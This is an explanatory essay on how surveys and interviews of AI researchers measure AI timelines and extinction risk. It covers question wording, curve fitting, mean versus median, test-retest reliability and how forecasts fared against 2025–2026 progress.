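In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Katja Grace says it is unlikely that ESPAI's 5% really stands for a minuscule chance. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt they had to give a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they also meant tiny chances. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once, and that the lower answers may not be more reliable. If they were, people who think about AI risk at length should give far lower estimates, but the ESPAI respondents who had thought most about it gave somewhat higher ones.

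The argument about whole numbers answers the concern about clumsy rounding, but it does not address the public survey. The graduates in that survey did not answer 0% or 1% either. Their median for extinction from any cause was 5%, the same as ESPAI's for AI, and it still fell sharply when the question changed. Large answers can still be unstable if people make them up on the spot. The evidence from people who had thought more is also weak, because people can read about AI risk without comparing its probability with that of a lightning strike.

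Better reasons to expect a smaller effect among experts are that AI researchers work with numbers and that some had a view before the survey. Grace and colleagues suggest that expertise and quantitative training may protect respondents from such large shifts. But even a shift far smaller than the public's would matter. If the new format lowered every expert's answer only tenfold, the median would fall from 5% to 0.5%. An experiment on a few hundred conference authors would show whether anything like this happens. Until then, ESPAI's extinction figures are best read as the answers researchers give when asked for a percentage.

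### What a survey team can do

ESPAI randomly assigns people to different forms of a question, which shows how much the form affects their answers. Also varying the numbers given in the question would help identify what causes the differences.

Reports should give the results for each form of the question separately, at least beside any combined figure. Adamczewski observes that earlier ESPAI reports kept HLMI and FAOL apart but merged fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers in the main results. He favours a single headline estimate with the separate results available, and the case for merging depends on how one combines the curves. Even so, readers can judge how firm the date is from "2040 or 2057, depending on the question", but not from 2047 alone.

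Checks work best while respondents can still correct their answers. ESPAI's respondents typed numbers into boxes and never saw the curves that the team later fitted to them. A questionnaire could flag a probability that is lower for a later date than for an earlier one, and let the respondent correct it. It could also restate an answer: "You gave a 30% chance by 2043, so you think it 70% likely that this will not have happened by then." Drawing the curve as people answer may also help. In *A Competition Among New Methods For Eliciting Probability Distributions*, Rothschild, Goldstein and Teschner compared seven graphical tools with the traditional method among laypeople and found that the most complicated tools took less time and gave more accurate results.

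Asking first whether the event will ever happen would let respondents who doubt it say so. For very small chances, the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris propose comparisons, such as whether the risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. A few such comparisons would show whether someone has one in a hundred or one in a million in mind before they type a number.

A survey team could add a page of training explaining that the chances are running totals, that 50% means "as likely as not", and that answers such as 0.1% are acceptable. The team would have to choose the examples carefully, since the lightning and the newborn president may be what moved the public's estimates. It could test whether the page helps by showing it to a random half of respondents and comparing the gap between answers to the two forms in each half. It could also ask a small group both forms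 at the end of the survey, show them where their answers conflict, and ask which answer they stand by.

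## Turning many answers into one figure

Grace and colleagues got the ESPAI date of 2047 for HLMI by fitting a curve to the answers of each of 1,714 people and averaging the curves. Other reasonable ways of combining the answers change some of the results by decades.

### Fitting a curve to three points

Take a respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The team looks for a gamma distribution that matches these answers. Gamma distributions are a family of curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%:

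$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^k}\int_0^t x^{k-1}e^{-x/\theta}\,dx$$

Here *F(t)* is the chance that HLMI has arrived within *t* years. The curve has two adjustable parameters, *k*, which sets its shape, and *θ*, which stretches or squeezes it in time. The team picks the pair that minimizes the sum of the squared gaps between the person's probabilities and the curve. For this respondent, *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 fit well, and the curve reaches the three probabilities after about 5, 20 and 53 years.

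A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's answers but usually misses the third. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 200, because they think AI will either succeed soon or get stuck for a long time. The best-fitting curve matches the first two answers but reaches 90% after 35 years instead of 200. By 200 years it is at almost 100%, so the person's one-in-ten chance that HLMI has still not arrived has become practically zero. The squared-gap rule barely penalises this, because the gap between 90% and almost 100% is only about 0.1.

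Adamczewski found real cases like this. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The typical fit was acceptable, but in roughly the worst 15% of fits, the curve was far off from at least one of the person's three answers.

### Averaging the curves

For each future year, the team takes the mean of the probabilities on all respondents' curves. The published date is the year this mean reaches 50%. It is not the median respondent's date, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls it a "median estimate". The median answer for the 50% point was 2043 in one form of the question and 2063 in the other.

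Averaging the years directly would be simpler, but a few very late answers would dominate the result. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median year for a 50% chance was 2040 and the mean was 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none before 2012. The effect is much larger in ESPAI, where the team recorded "never" as 100 million years. Among people who named a year for a 50% chance of FAOL, the median wait was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000. Three answers of "never" would be enough to produce that mean. Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so one person among 1,714 can move the mean probability by at most 0.06 percentage points.

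Probabilities can be combined using the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. The median is the middle answer. The geometric mean of odds is found by converting each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), multiplying the odds of all *n* people, taking the *n*th root and converting the result back into a probability. The table shows all three for invented answers from three experts.

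| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Expert B | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Expert C | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Mean | 20% | 37% | 56% |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5% | 21% | 72% |

For 20 years, the experts' odds are 4, 0.43 and 0.0101. Their product is 0.0173, and its cube root is 0.26. Odds of 0.26 correspond to a probability of 21%.

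The choice of method matters to anyone planning for an early arrival. If we draw straight lines between the columns, the mean reaches 20% after 10 years, the median after 15 and the geometric mean after almost 20. All three reach 50% after about 40 years, so a report that gave only that date would leave out this difference.

The methods also differ in how they treat extreme answers. If Expert C lowers the 20-year answer from 1% to 0.01%, the mean hardly changes and the median stays at 30%, but the geometric mean drops from 21% to 5%. That drop is appropriate if C has strong grounds for being so sure, but it seriously distorts the result if C is merely overconfident. An answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, whatever A and B answered.

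Many ESPAI respondents answered 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski could not apply the geometric mean to the raw data. He tried capping the extreme answers, but the result depended heavily on the cap. Capping answers at 10% and 90% gave roughly the same curve as the ordinary mean. Using the ordinary mean is therefore a little like ignoring any confidence beyond 90%, which is odd in a survey that asks half its respondents for the year when the chance reaches 90%.

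### Why 2047 became 2073

Adamczewski's reanalysis of the 2023 data tested which analysis choices affect the result. He replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points, tried several other standard families, and changed the rule for measuring the gaps. None of these changes moved the combined curve much, even though the gamma distribution fit individual answers poorly.

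Two other changes mattered. He pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers, reasoning that both questions are about when machines will be able to do everything, and took the median of the curves instead of the mean.

| Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

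(His rerun of the FAOL calculation gives 2110 for a 50% chance, where Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from pooling the questions. When Adamczewski applied his own methods to each question separately, he got 50% dates very close to the published ones.

Using the median changes the ends of the curve. The pooled 80% date of 2103 is earlier than the HLMI-only date of 2110, even though half the pooled forecasts are the much later FAOL ones. If a quarter of respondents think an event will stay very unlikely for centuries, the mean can't get much above 75% in that time, but the median can reach 100%. The narrower span from 2048 to 2103 therefore doesn't mean that the experts were more certain than the earlier analysis suggested. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement, and chose it mainly for convenience, because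 it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities or years.

He is moderately confident that the two results should be pooled. He argues that readers will remember one number whatever the researchers publish, and that separate results let people choose the one they like. Of the seven papers he found that cited either result, six gave only the HLMI figure and one gave both. The surveyors had noticed the problem themselves. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) called its own headline "a complicated aggregate forecast" that "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers.

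Pooling has drawbacks too. Nobody answered the pooled question, and 2073 is a compromise between two groups, one whose combined forecast reached 50% decades earlier and one whose combined forecast reached it decades later. The date also depends on weighting the two questions equally. More than twice as many people answered about HLMI, so Adamczewski had to draw repeatedly from the FAOL answers to balance them. Counting each respondent once would have given an earlier date. Until someone knows why the two questions get such different answers, reporting "2047 for every task, 2116 for every occupation" is more informative than reporting 2073.

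### A median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%

The choice of average matters even more for estimates of risk. In 2023, the 1,321 answers to ESPAI's question about AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%. Reports often give only one of these. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes a mean of 14.4%, which comes from a version of the question with a 100-year limit. It leaves out the median for that version, which was also 5%. Someone who had read elsewhere that researchers put the risk at 5% could easily conclude that a newer survey had produced an estimate nearly three times as high.

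A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents said 5% or less and at least half said 5% or more. The median does not depend on how far above 5% the higher answers are. If everyone who gave more than 10% had said 90% instead, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would have risen above 42%.

The mean reflects the high answers, but few respondents may hold a view close to it. In the published figures, about 47% of respondents gave more than 10%. The other 53% must have averaged no more than about 5%, since most of them were at or below the median. For the overall mean to be 16.2%, the first group must have averaged roughly 28% to 35%. The 16.2% therefore combines the answers of a slight majority who saw a low risk and a large minority whose average was around 30%.

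Which figure to use depends on the purpose. Someone who has to act on the survey, and has no reason to trust one respondent over another, should use the mean, because treating all 1,321 respondents as equally likely to be right gives that figure. For describing opinion in the field, the median is safer, since answers of 50% that stand for "no idea" hardly affect it. The shares of respondents above and below certain levels are better still.

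The mean and the median both work badly when opinion splits into two clusters. Suppose 51 of 100 experts give an event a 2% chance and 49 give it 98%. The mean is about 49%, which nobody believes. The median is 2%, but it changes to 98% if two people in the larger group switch sides. Adamczewski found a similar split for FAOL. On the fitted curves for 2080 and 2100, one large group of respondents had probabilities near zero and another had probabilities near 100%. Part of the split may come from the curves, which for half the respondents extend beyond the last year in the question. He found no split this strong for HLMI.

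Opinion on risk may also be clustered. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Field's survey identified two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and rates the risk low, and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent and rates the risk high. If so, the size of each camp is more informative than any average across them.

### Disagreement, uncertainty and sampling error

A mean forecast of a 50% chance by 2050 could come from a field in which every expert says 50%, or from one in which half say 0% and half say 100%. The mean alone therefore doesn't show whether the experts are all unsure, or are all certain but disagree, in which case half of them must be wrong.

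For a yes-or-no event, a simple identity separates the two. If expert *i* gives probability *pᵢ* and the mean is *p̄*, then

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p) = \text{average of } p_i(1-p_i) \;+\; \text{variance of the } p_i$$

The left side measures the uncertainty in the combined forecast, which is zero at 0% or 100% and greatest at 50%. The first term on the right is the experts' own uncertainty, and the second is their disagreement. The preprint by Grace and colleagues reports a standard deviation of 23 percentage points for the extinction answers, which is a variance of 0.053. The mean is 16.2%, so the left side is 0.136. Disagreement therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the total, and the experts' own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

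Sampling error is the amount by which the average would vary if the team had happened to reach different people from the same population. For a mean, it is usually measured by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of respondents. It was 1.8 percentage points in 2022, when 149 people answered the extinction question, and 0.6 in 2023, when 1,321 did. The larger sample made the average about three times as precise, but the researchers disagreed about as much as before, with a standard deviation of 23 points compared with 22 in 2022.

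The shaded band around the average curve in ESPAI's graphs is easy to misread because it shows only sampling error, not how much respondents disagree. Adamczewski reports that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire graph, so he shades the middle half instead. In his pooled results, the middle half ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. Some of this spread comes from asking people different questions, so it overstates how much they would disagree if they had all answered the same one.

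### What a fair sentence contains

VentureBeat reduced the 2023 survey to a headline about a 50% chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years. Adamczewski suggests a one-sentence summary that gives two points on the curve, with full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. The summary shows that the forecast is uncertain, but its opening words, "surveyed experts think", still suggest that the experts agree. His longer version adds the range from 1% to 60%.

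A fair summary should say who answered and when, keep close to the wording of the question, including any assumptions it required, and name the type of average. It should also indicate the spread and mention any other wording that produced a very different result. For the dates, it might read: "In an October 2023 survey that 15% of invited AI authors answered, the average forecast, assuming science continued undisrupted, gave machines a 10% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Respondents asked about every occupation instead did not reach 50% until 2116. Individual forecasts varied widely."

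Kestin and Soares come close to this standard for risk. They quote ESPAI's question in full and give the median, the mean and the number of respondents. Adding the spread and the response rate gives: "In October 2023, ESPAI asked published AI researchers for the chance that AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16%, and about a quarter of them gave roughly 20% or higher. The survey's response rate was 15%."

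## Checking results against later surveys and against events

The HLMI date of 2047 comes from answers that researchers gave in a single month. AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI venues four times with almost the same questions, which gives some idea of how much such a figure changes over time. Some of the forecasts can now also be checked against events.

### Four rounds of ESPAI

ESPAI asks about waiting times, not calendar years, so the table shows the results of the first three rounds in that form.

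| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Years until a 50% chance of HLMI | 45 | 37 | 24 |
| Years until a 50% chance of FAOL | 120 | 142 | 93 |
| Median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The forecast date for HLMI barely moved between the first two rounds, from 2061 to 2060. But AI Impacts pointed out in 2022 that the expected wait had become about eight years shorter in six years. If researchers had habitually answered "about 45 years", the date would have slipped to 2067. One would expect a steady date from people who had a view in 2016 and saw little in the next six years to change it. The forecast then fell by 13 years over what AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months", during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

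The fourth round took place in December 2024, according to the writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. AI Impacts titled its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, which suggests that the dates moved earlier again. (It also calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 1,198 more respondents.)

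Most of the 13-year fall was probably a real change in researchers' opinions, although different respondents, altered questions or chance could also produce a fall of that size. AI Impacts says the wording has stayed almost identical, apart from small updates to task descriptions and some added questions. The venues added in 2023 are also an unlikely cause, since their authors gave almost the same HLMI date as the others. Chance is harder to rule out, but even the fixed-years answers of 2023 gave a shorter wait than the 2022 survey.

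The FAOL result deserves less trust. It is hard to think of anything between 2016 and 2022 that should have made researchers expect slower automation of jobs without changing their HLMI forecasts. The FAOL date also depends partly on extrapolation, so small differences in the answers can shift it by decades.

Forecasts for narrower milestones changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved earlier by only about a year on average. Dates that were already near had less room to move earlier, but the contrast suggests that respondents revised their general outlook more than their views of particular tasks.

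The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but this is weak evidence that opinion was stable, since the median did not move in 2023 even though far fewer people gave 10% or more. AI Impacts notes that Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% on a similar question in 2019. Concern may have dipped and then recovered, or people may have given lower answers because the question was slightly different.

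### Asking the same people again

These comparisons don't measure the reliability of individual answers, because each round of ESPAI reports on a new set of respondents. A field's average can hold steady even if its members answer almost at random. If everyone drew their estimate of extinction risk at random from the same distribution, two large surveys would find nearly the same median, but a person's first answer wouldn't help predict their second.

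The direct test is to ask the same people twice and correlate their answers. If their true views *T* have not changed, and the random errors *E* are equally large in both rounds and unrelated to each other, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

It equals 1 when the answers contain no random error and 0 when they contain nothing else.

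With AI, the difficulty is choosing how long to wait. After a week people may remember what they wrote, and after a year they may have good reasons to answer differently. The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that a third round can separate error from change. Random error lowers the correlation between any two rounds by the same factor, however far apart they are, whereas real changes build up over time. If reliability is the same in every round, and people's views in the third depend on the first only through the second, then

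$$\text{reliability} = \frac{r_{12} \times r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

where *r₁₂* is the correlation between the first and second rounds, and so on. Suppose neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.6, and the first and third at 0.45. Reliability is then 0.36 / 0.45, or 0.8. Random error alone would have left neighbouring rounds correlated at 0.8, so the further drop to 0.6 reflects people changing their minds.

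Zhang and colleagues came close to a two-round test in 2019, when they contacted people who had answered ESPAI in 2016. The group's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could easily be due to chance. Kestin and Soares also questioned one audience twice, but with an hour of argument in between, so their result measures how much the event changed people's answers rather than how consistently they answer. LEAP could run the three-round test by repeating a few questions with its standing panel.

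FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts how the forecasts of named people changed between 2023 and 2026. Because it follows the same individuals, a change of sample can't explain the changes in their forecasts. But these people publish precise forecasts and revise them in public, so they are a poor guide to how consistently an ordinary conference author would answer.

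### Old answers in new reports

The results of the 2023 ESPAI came out about three months after people answered. More recent surveys have taken far longer. The UCL team collected its answers in June and July 2024 and published its paper in March 2026, about twenty months later. The 2024 results from ESPAI's fourth round came out in 2026, more than a year after the fieldwork. Grace had written in July 2025 that they "should be out soon", in a reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

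AI changed a great deal in between. The UCL respondents answered before OpenAI released its first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Todd reports that it was 94% by September 2026. Over roughly the same period, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from about $6.4 billion to $100 billion.

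One survey was open during such a change in opinion. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a forecasting survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Partway through, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath. The survey asked for the best score at the end of 2025, and *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* shows that o3 had passed the median forecast of the earlier respondents a year early. Those who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts. The two groups may differ in other ways, but a twelvefold improvement on the benchmark is enough to justify a higher forecast. ESPAI was also collecting responses in the month of the announcement, so its 2024 results may mix answers from before and after o3.

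Some answers go out of date faster than others. A forecast about mathematics from mid-2024 is probably more out of date than a researcher's worry about disinformation from the same week. Newer surveys could show which opinions have changed if they repeated the old questions. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, and takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. In the 2023 ESPAI, only about a third preferred slower progress. Opinion may well have shifted, but the difference between the two results doesn't measure by how much, because ESPAI asked which rate of progress would make people most optimistic about humanity's future and did not offer stopping as an answer.

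### The mathematics that came early

The 2024 ESPAI asked when AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Todd gives the median answer as about 2054. AI did so in 2026, the same year AI Impacts published the forecast. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture, which was a long-standing problem, though not a Millennium one. In September, according to Todd, AI also seems to have solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

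A median date of 2054 still leaves some chance of a solution by 2026. Someone who gives the solution an even chance of coming by 2054, and the same chance of coming in each year if it hasn't already come, implicitly gives it about a 4% chance of coming by September 2026. On the same assumption, someone whose 50% date was five years away would have given it about 21%. The early solution is therefore about five times as likely on the second view, which is substantial evidence against the first but doesn't refute it by itself. Hundreds of solved problems also don't count as hundreds of separate misses, because the same advance in AI produced most of the solutions.

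The 2023 respondents also misjudged the order of events when they put a best-selling AI novel about 20 years ahead of a solution to a famous mathematics problem. But few of them were asked about both, fewer than one in a hundred if the survey drew each person's four tasks independently. The 20-year gap therefore comes mostly from comparing one group's forecasts about novels with another group's forecasts about mathematics.

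Forecasts of milestones like these are easier to score when they prove too slow than when they prove too optimistic. ESPAI asks when a task will be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could make AI do it within a year if it chose to. A proof shows that AI can do the mathematics, but the lack of an AI-written bestseller would not show that AI is unable to write one, because the laboratories may not have tried, or readers may avoid books by machines. In addition, by 2026 an event forecast for 2054 can have come early but cannot yet be late. Respondents in 2023 also gave several milestones at least an even chance by 2028, including AI building a payments website from scratch, and it is too early to call any of those forecasts too optimistic. A list of ESPAI's failures drawn up today will therefore lean towards forecasts that were too slow, even if the full record is eventually more mixed.

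### Forecasts with a closing date

The AI Digest survey avoided this problem by asking about a fixed date, December 31, 2025. Epoch AI scored the median forecasts of the survey's 421 respondents regardless of how the questions turned out.

| At the end of 2025 | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
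| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

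The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, though too high for software repairs and too low for cybersecurity and computer use. The 40% forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect in large part because some people answered after o3 was announced and could see how far the record had jumped. The median among those who answered before the announcement was below 24%.

The questionnaire caused part of the error on revenue. Its starting point of $4.7 billion used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is closer to the actual result but still far short of it. Most of the error came from not foreseeing that revenue would grow almost fivefold.

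The survey also asked for the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

$$(p - o)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The three medians have an average score of 0.26, slightly worse than that. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the poor score on weapons fits a study Epoch AI mentions, in which biology experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated how much AI could help non-experts.

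These forecasters were not typical of AI researchers. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Those who expected it by then were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later, so a good record of forecasting next year's benchmark scores is evidently little help in deciding whose HLMI date to believe.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

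The XPT allows a more direct comparison because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the probability each group had given to the four AI results that occurred by mid-2025. Three were scores on standard tests, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

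| What happened | Chance given by experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Top score on MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Top score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Top score on QuALITY, understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave every result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did, though neither group gave any of them more than a 50% chance. On the Olympiad question, the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, both close to the worst possible score. The experts did better on the AI questions, but the two groups did about equally well across the XPT as a whole.

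Todd found the same order when he compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but AI had reached three times that score by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a skilled person three hours, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of the year, but the companies had passed that figure by July. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic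 growth or employment.

Like ESPAI's milestones, some of these forecasts were checked before their deadlines. In October, a forecast for December could already have proved too slow but not yet too fast. Todd acknowledges that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Even so, the misses on mathematics, long software tasks and revenue were all underestimates, and so were forecasts for 2025 that had already closed, such as the one for the share of work tasks done with AI's help (4% expected, 5.7% actual).

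The groups' relative skill is harder to judge from these results. Nearly all the AI questions depend on how fast AI improves, so when progress is fast, forecasters who expected it score well whether or not they had good reasons. If progress had stalled in 2025, company leaders, who have a commercial interest in sounding confident, would have scored badly, and the superforecasters' caution would have looked wise. The results give some reason to prefer AI researchers to superforecasters on how soon AI will reach a given level of ability, but they are much weaker evidence about who is better at judging its effects on society.

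### What a wrong forecast counts against

The researchers who put the mathematics milestone at 2054 were wrong, which is a reason not to plan around ESPAI's dates. Other evidence from the time still suggests that the survey recorded their beliefs correctly, because many people who followed AI closely also found such progress far-fetched. The XPT's experts gave Olympiad gold an 8.6% chance by 2025. Todd, who was more bullish than most, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by December 2027. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

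Wrong forecasts can reveal bad measurement when the errors depend on how the questionnaire was written. An outdated revenue figure lowered the AI Digest forecasts, and ESPAI's two ways of asking about HLMI produced answers of 2040 and 2057, though the respondents presumably held the same beliefs. An accurate forecast doesn't prove that the measurement was good either. The 40% forecast for FrontierMath matched the outcome, but it didn't reflect the views of people who answered before o3, and most likely didn't reflect the views of those who answered after it.

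Grace makes two arguments for ESPAI in the AI Impacts *FAQ*, and the second depends more on the forecasts being accurate. The first is that people often assumed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey showed otherwise. That finding holds even if the forecasts fail, because it is about what researchers think. The second is that policy rests on guesses about the future anyway, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than a decision-maker's unspoken ones. This argument is weaker if researchers' dates are consistently too late, though a policymaker could allow for the error by assuming earlier dates. It is unclear how much earlier they should be, because HLMI requires machines to do every task. Its date therefore depends on the hardest task, and a proof in 2026 is little help in estimating when a robot will match a plumber.

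The extinction estimates can't be checked this way. If AI never causes a catastrophe, that will be consistent with a risk of 0.1%, 5% or 30%. People's accuracy on other questions can't be used to judge these estimates either, because the Forecasting Research Institute found little connection between how accurate XPT participants were in the short run and how likely they thought extinction was.

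## How interviews are done and where they go wrong

A questionnaire can record that someone puts the risk of extinction at 5%, but an interviewer can also ask what they were picturing and whether they thought the question made sense. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* sorts interviews by how much the researcher fixes beforehand. A structured interview is in effect a questionnaire read aloud, while an open interview is closer to free conversation. Studies of AI researchers usually use semi-structured interviews. The interviewer works from a guide of topics and open-ended questions, but can follow up an interesting answer or skip a question.

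Researchers often revise the interview guide after the first few conversations, as they learn what is worth asking. The twentieth person may therefore get different questions from the first, which makes the answers harder to count.

### What a follow-up question can recover

In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reported on 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. FAR AI, a research organisation, funded and published the work. McLean defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply than a person, and asked what the first one would look like. Participants often called the definition bad, or said another question was more interesting and answered that instead. On a written form, the same people might have entered a date beside a definition they rejected, and the researchers would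 not have known about the objection.

An interview also shows what an expert means by a probability. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent extreme inequality at about 5%, and she thought such inequality could also ruin humanity's long-term prospects. Her answer to a survey question about "existential catastrophe" would have depended on whether she counted inequality. Alex Turner considered a takeover possible, but only because a person might order an AI to carry one out. Someone who expects AI to pursue goals of its own could give the same probability but would want quite different precautions.

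Interviewees sometimes give conditional answers. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers whether companies would release AI systems that can greatly speed up AI research or keep them for internal use. Of the 20 who addressed this clearly, six would not choose. Some of them thought it would depend on the company, or on whether the government stepped in.

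Other people doubt that the question is worth answering. Many of McLean's participants complained that estimating the probability of catastrophe was unhelpful. Daniel Filan thought human-level AI was possible within ten years and that it would be strange if it took more than a century, but said that putting numbers on this would add little. On a survey form, he would have had to either give a number he had little confidence in or leave the question blank.

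The reasons people give in an interview still call for some caution. If Zaller and Feldman are right that people answer from whatever considerations come to mind, interviewees may also put together their explanations on the spot. Someone who fluently explains a 5% estimate may be giving arguments that support it rather than the reasoning that led to it.

### Twenty-five researchers on automating AI research

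Field and his co-authors held their interviews in August and September 2025. Field also ran the 2025 survey of 111 AI experts. The interviews covered the prospect of AI taking over the work of AI researchers. Some people expect this to lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI designs a better one until the process no longer needs people.

The team invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven had written papers found in a literature search on the subject, eight came from relevant workshops at two machine-learning conferences, and ten came through earlier interviewees' recommendations and contacts made at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The team asked interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them, which helps keep recommendations from staying within one circle of friends.

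| Where they worked | People |
|---|---|
| Leading AI company (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI) | 7 |
| Formerly at one of these companies | 4 |
| University | 9 |
| Other company | 3 |
| Nonprofit | 2 |

The interview guide had 14 core questions, and each interview took 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer first asked what had brought the person to their work, then how AI might speed up AI research, whether they expected an intelligence explosion, and what companies would do with such systems. Questions towards the end covered risks, possible remedies and "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a strong response if AI crosses them. The interviewer gave everyone the same definition of each technical term when it first came up.

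The team recorded the calls, transcribed them with speech-recognition software, removed names and replaced employers with general descriptions. Participants could check their quotations before publication. Field read the transcripts and tagged recurring ideas. This approach is called inductive coding because the categories come from the material instead of a list drawn up in advance. For the charts that sort participants into camps, the team gave the transcripts one at a time to the language model Claude and told it to classify each person's position.

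According to the abstract, 20 of the 25 interviewees identified the automation of AI research as "one of the most severe and urgent AI risks". The most common reason, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would worsen other AI risks by speeding everything up. In 17, interviewees worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it.

Most interviewees at the leading companies thought that steady improvement would lead from today's coding assistants to automated researchers, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. All the company interviewees said their colleagues discussed the subject regularly, but academics had often given it little thought. One academic said that people who raise it at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

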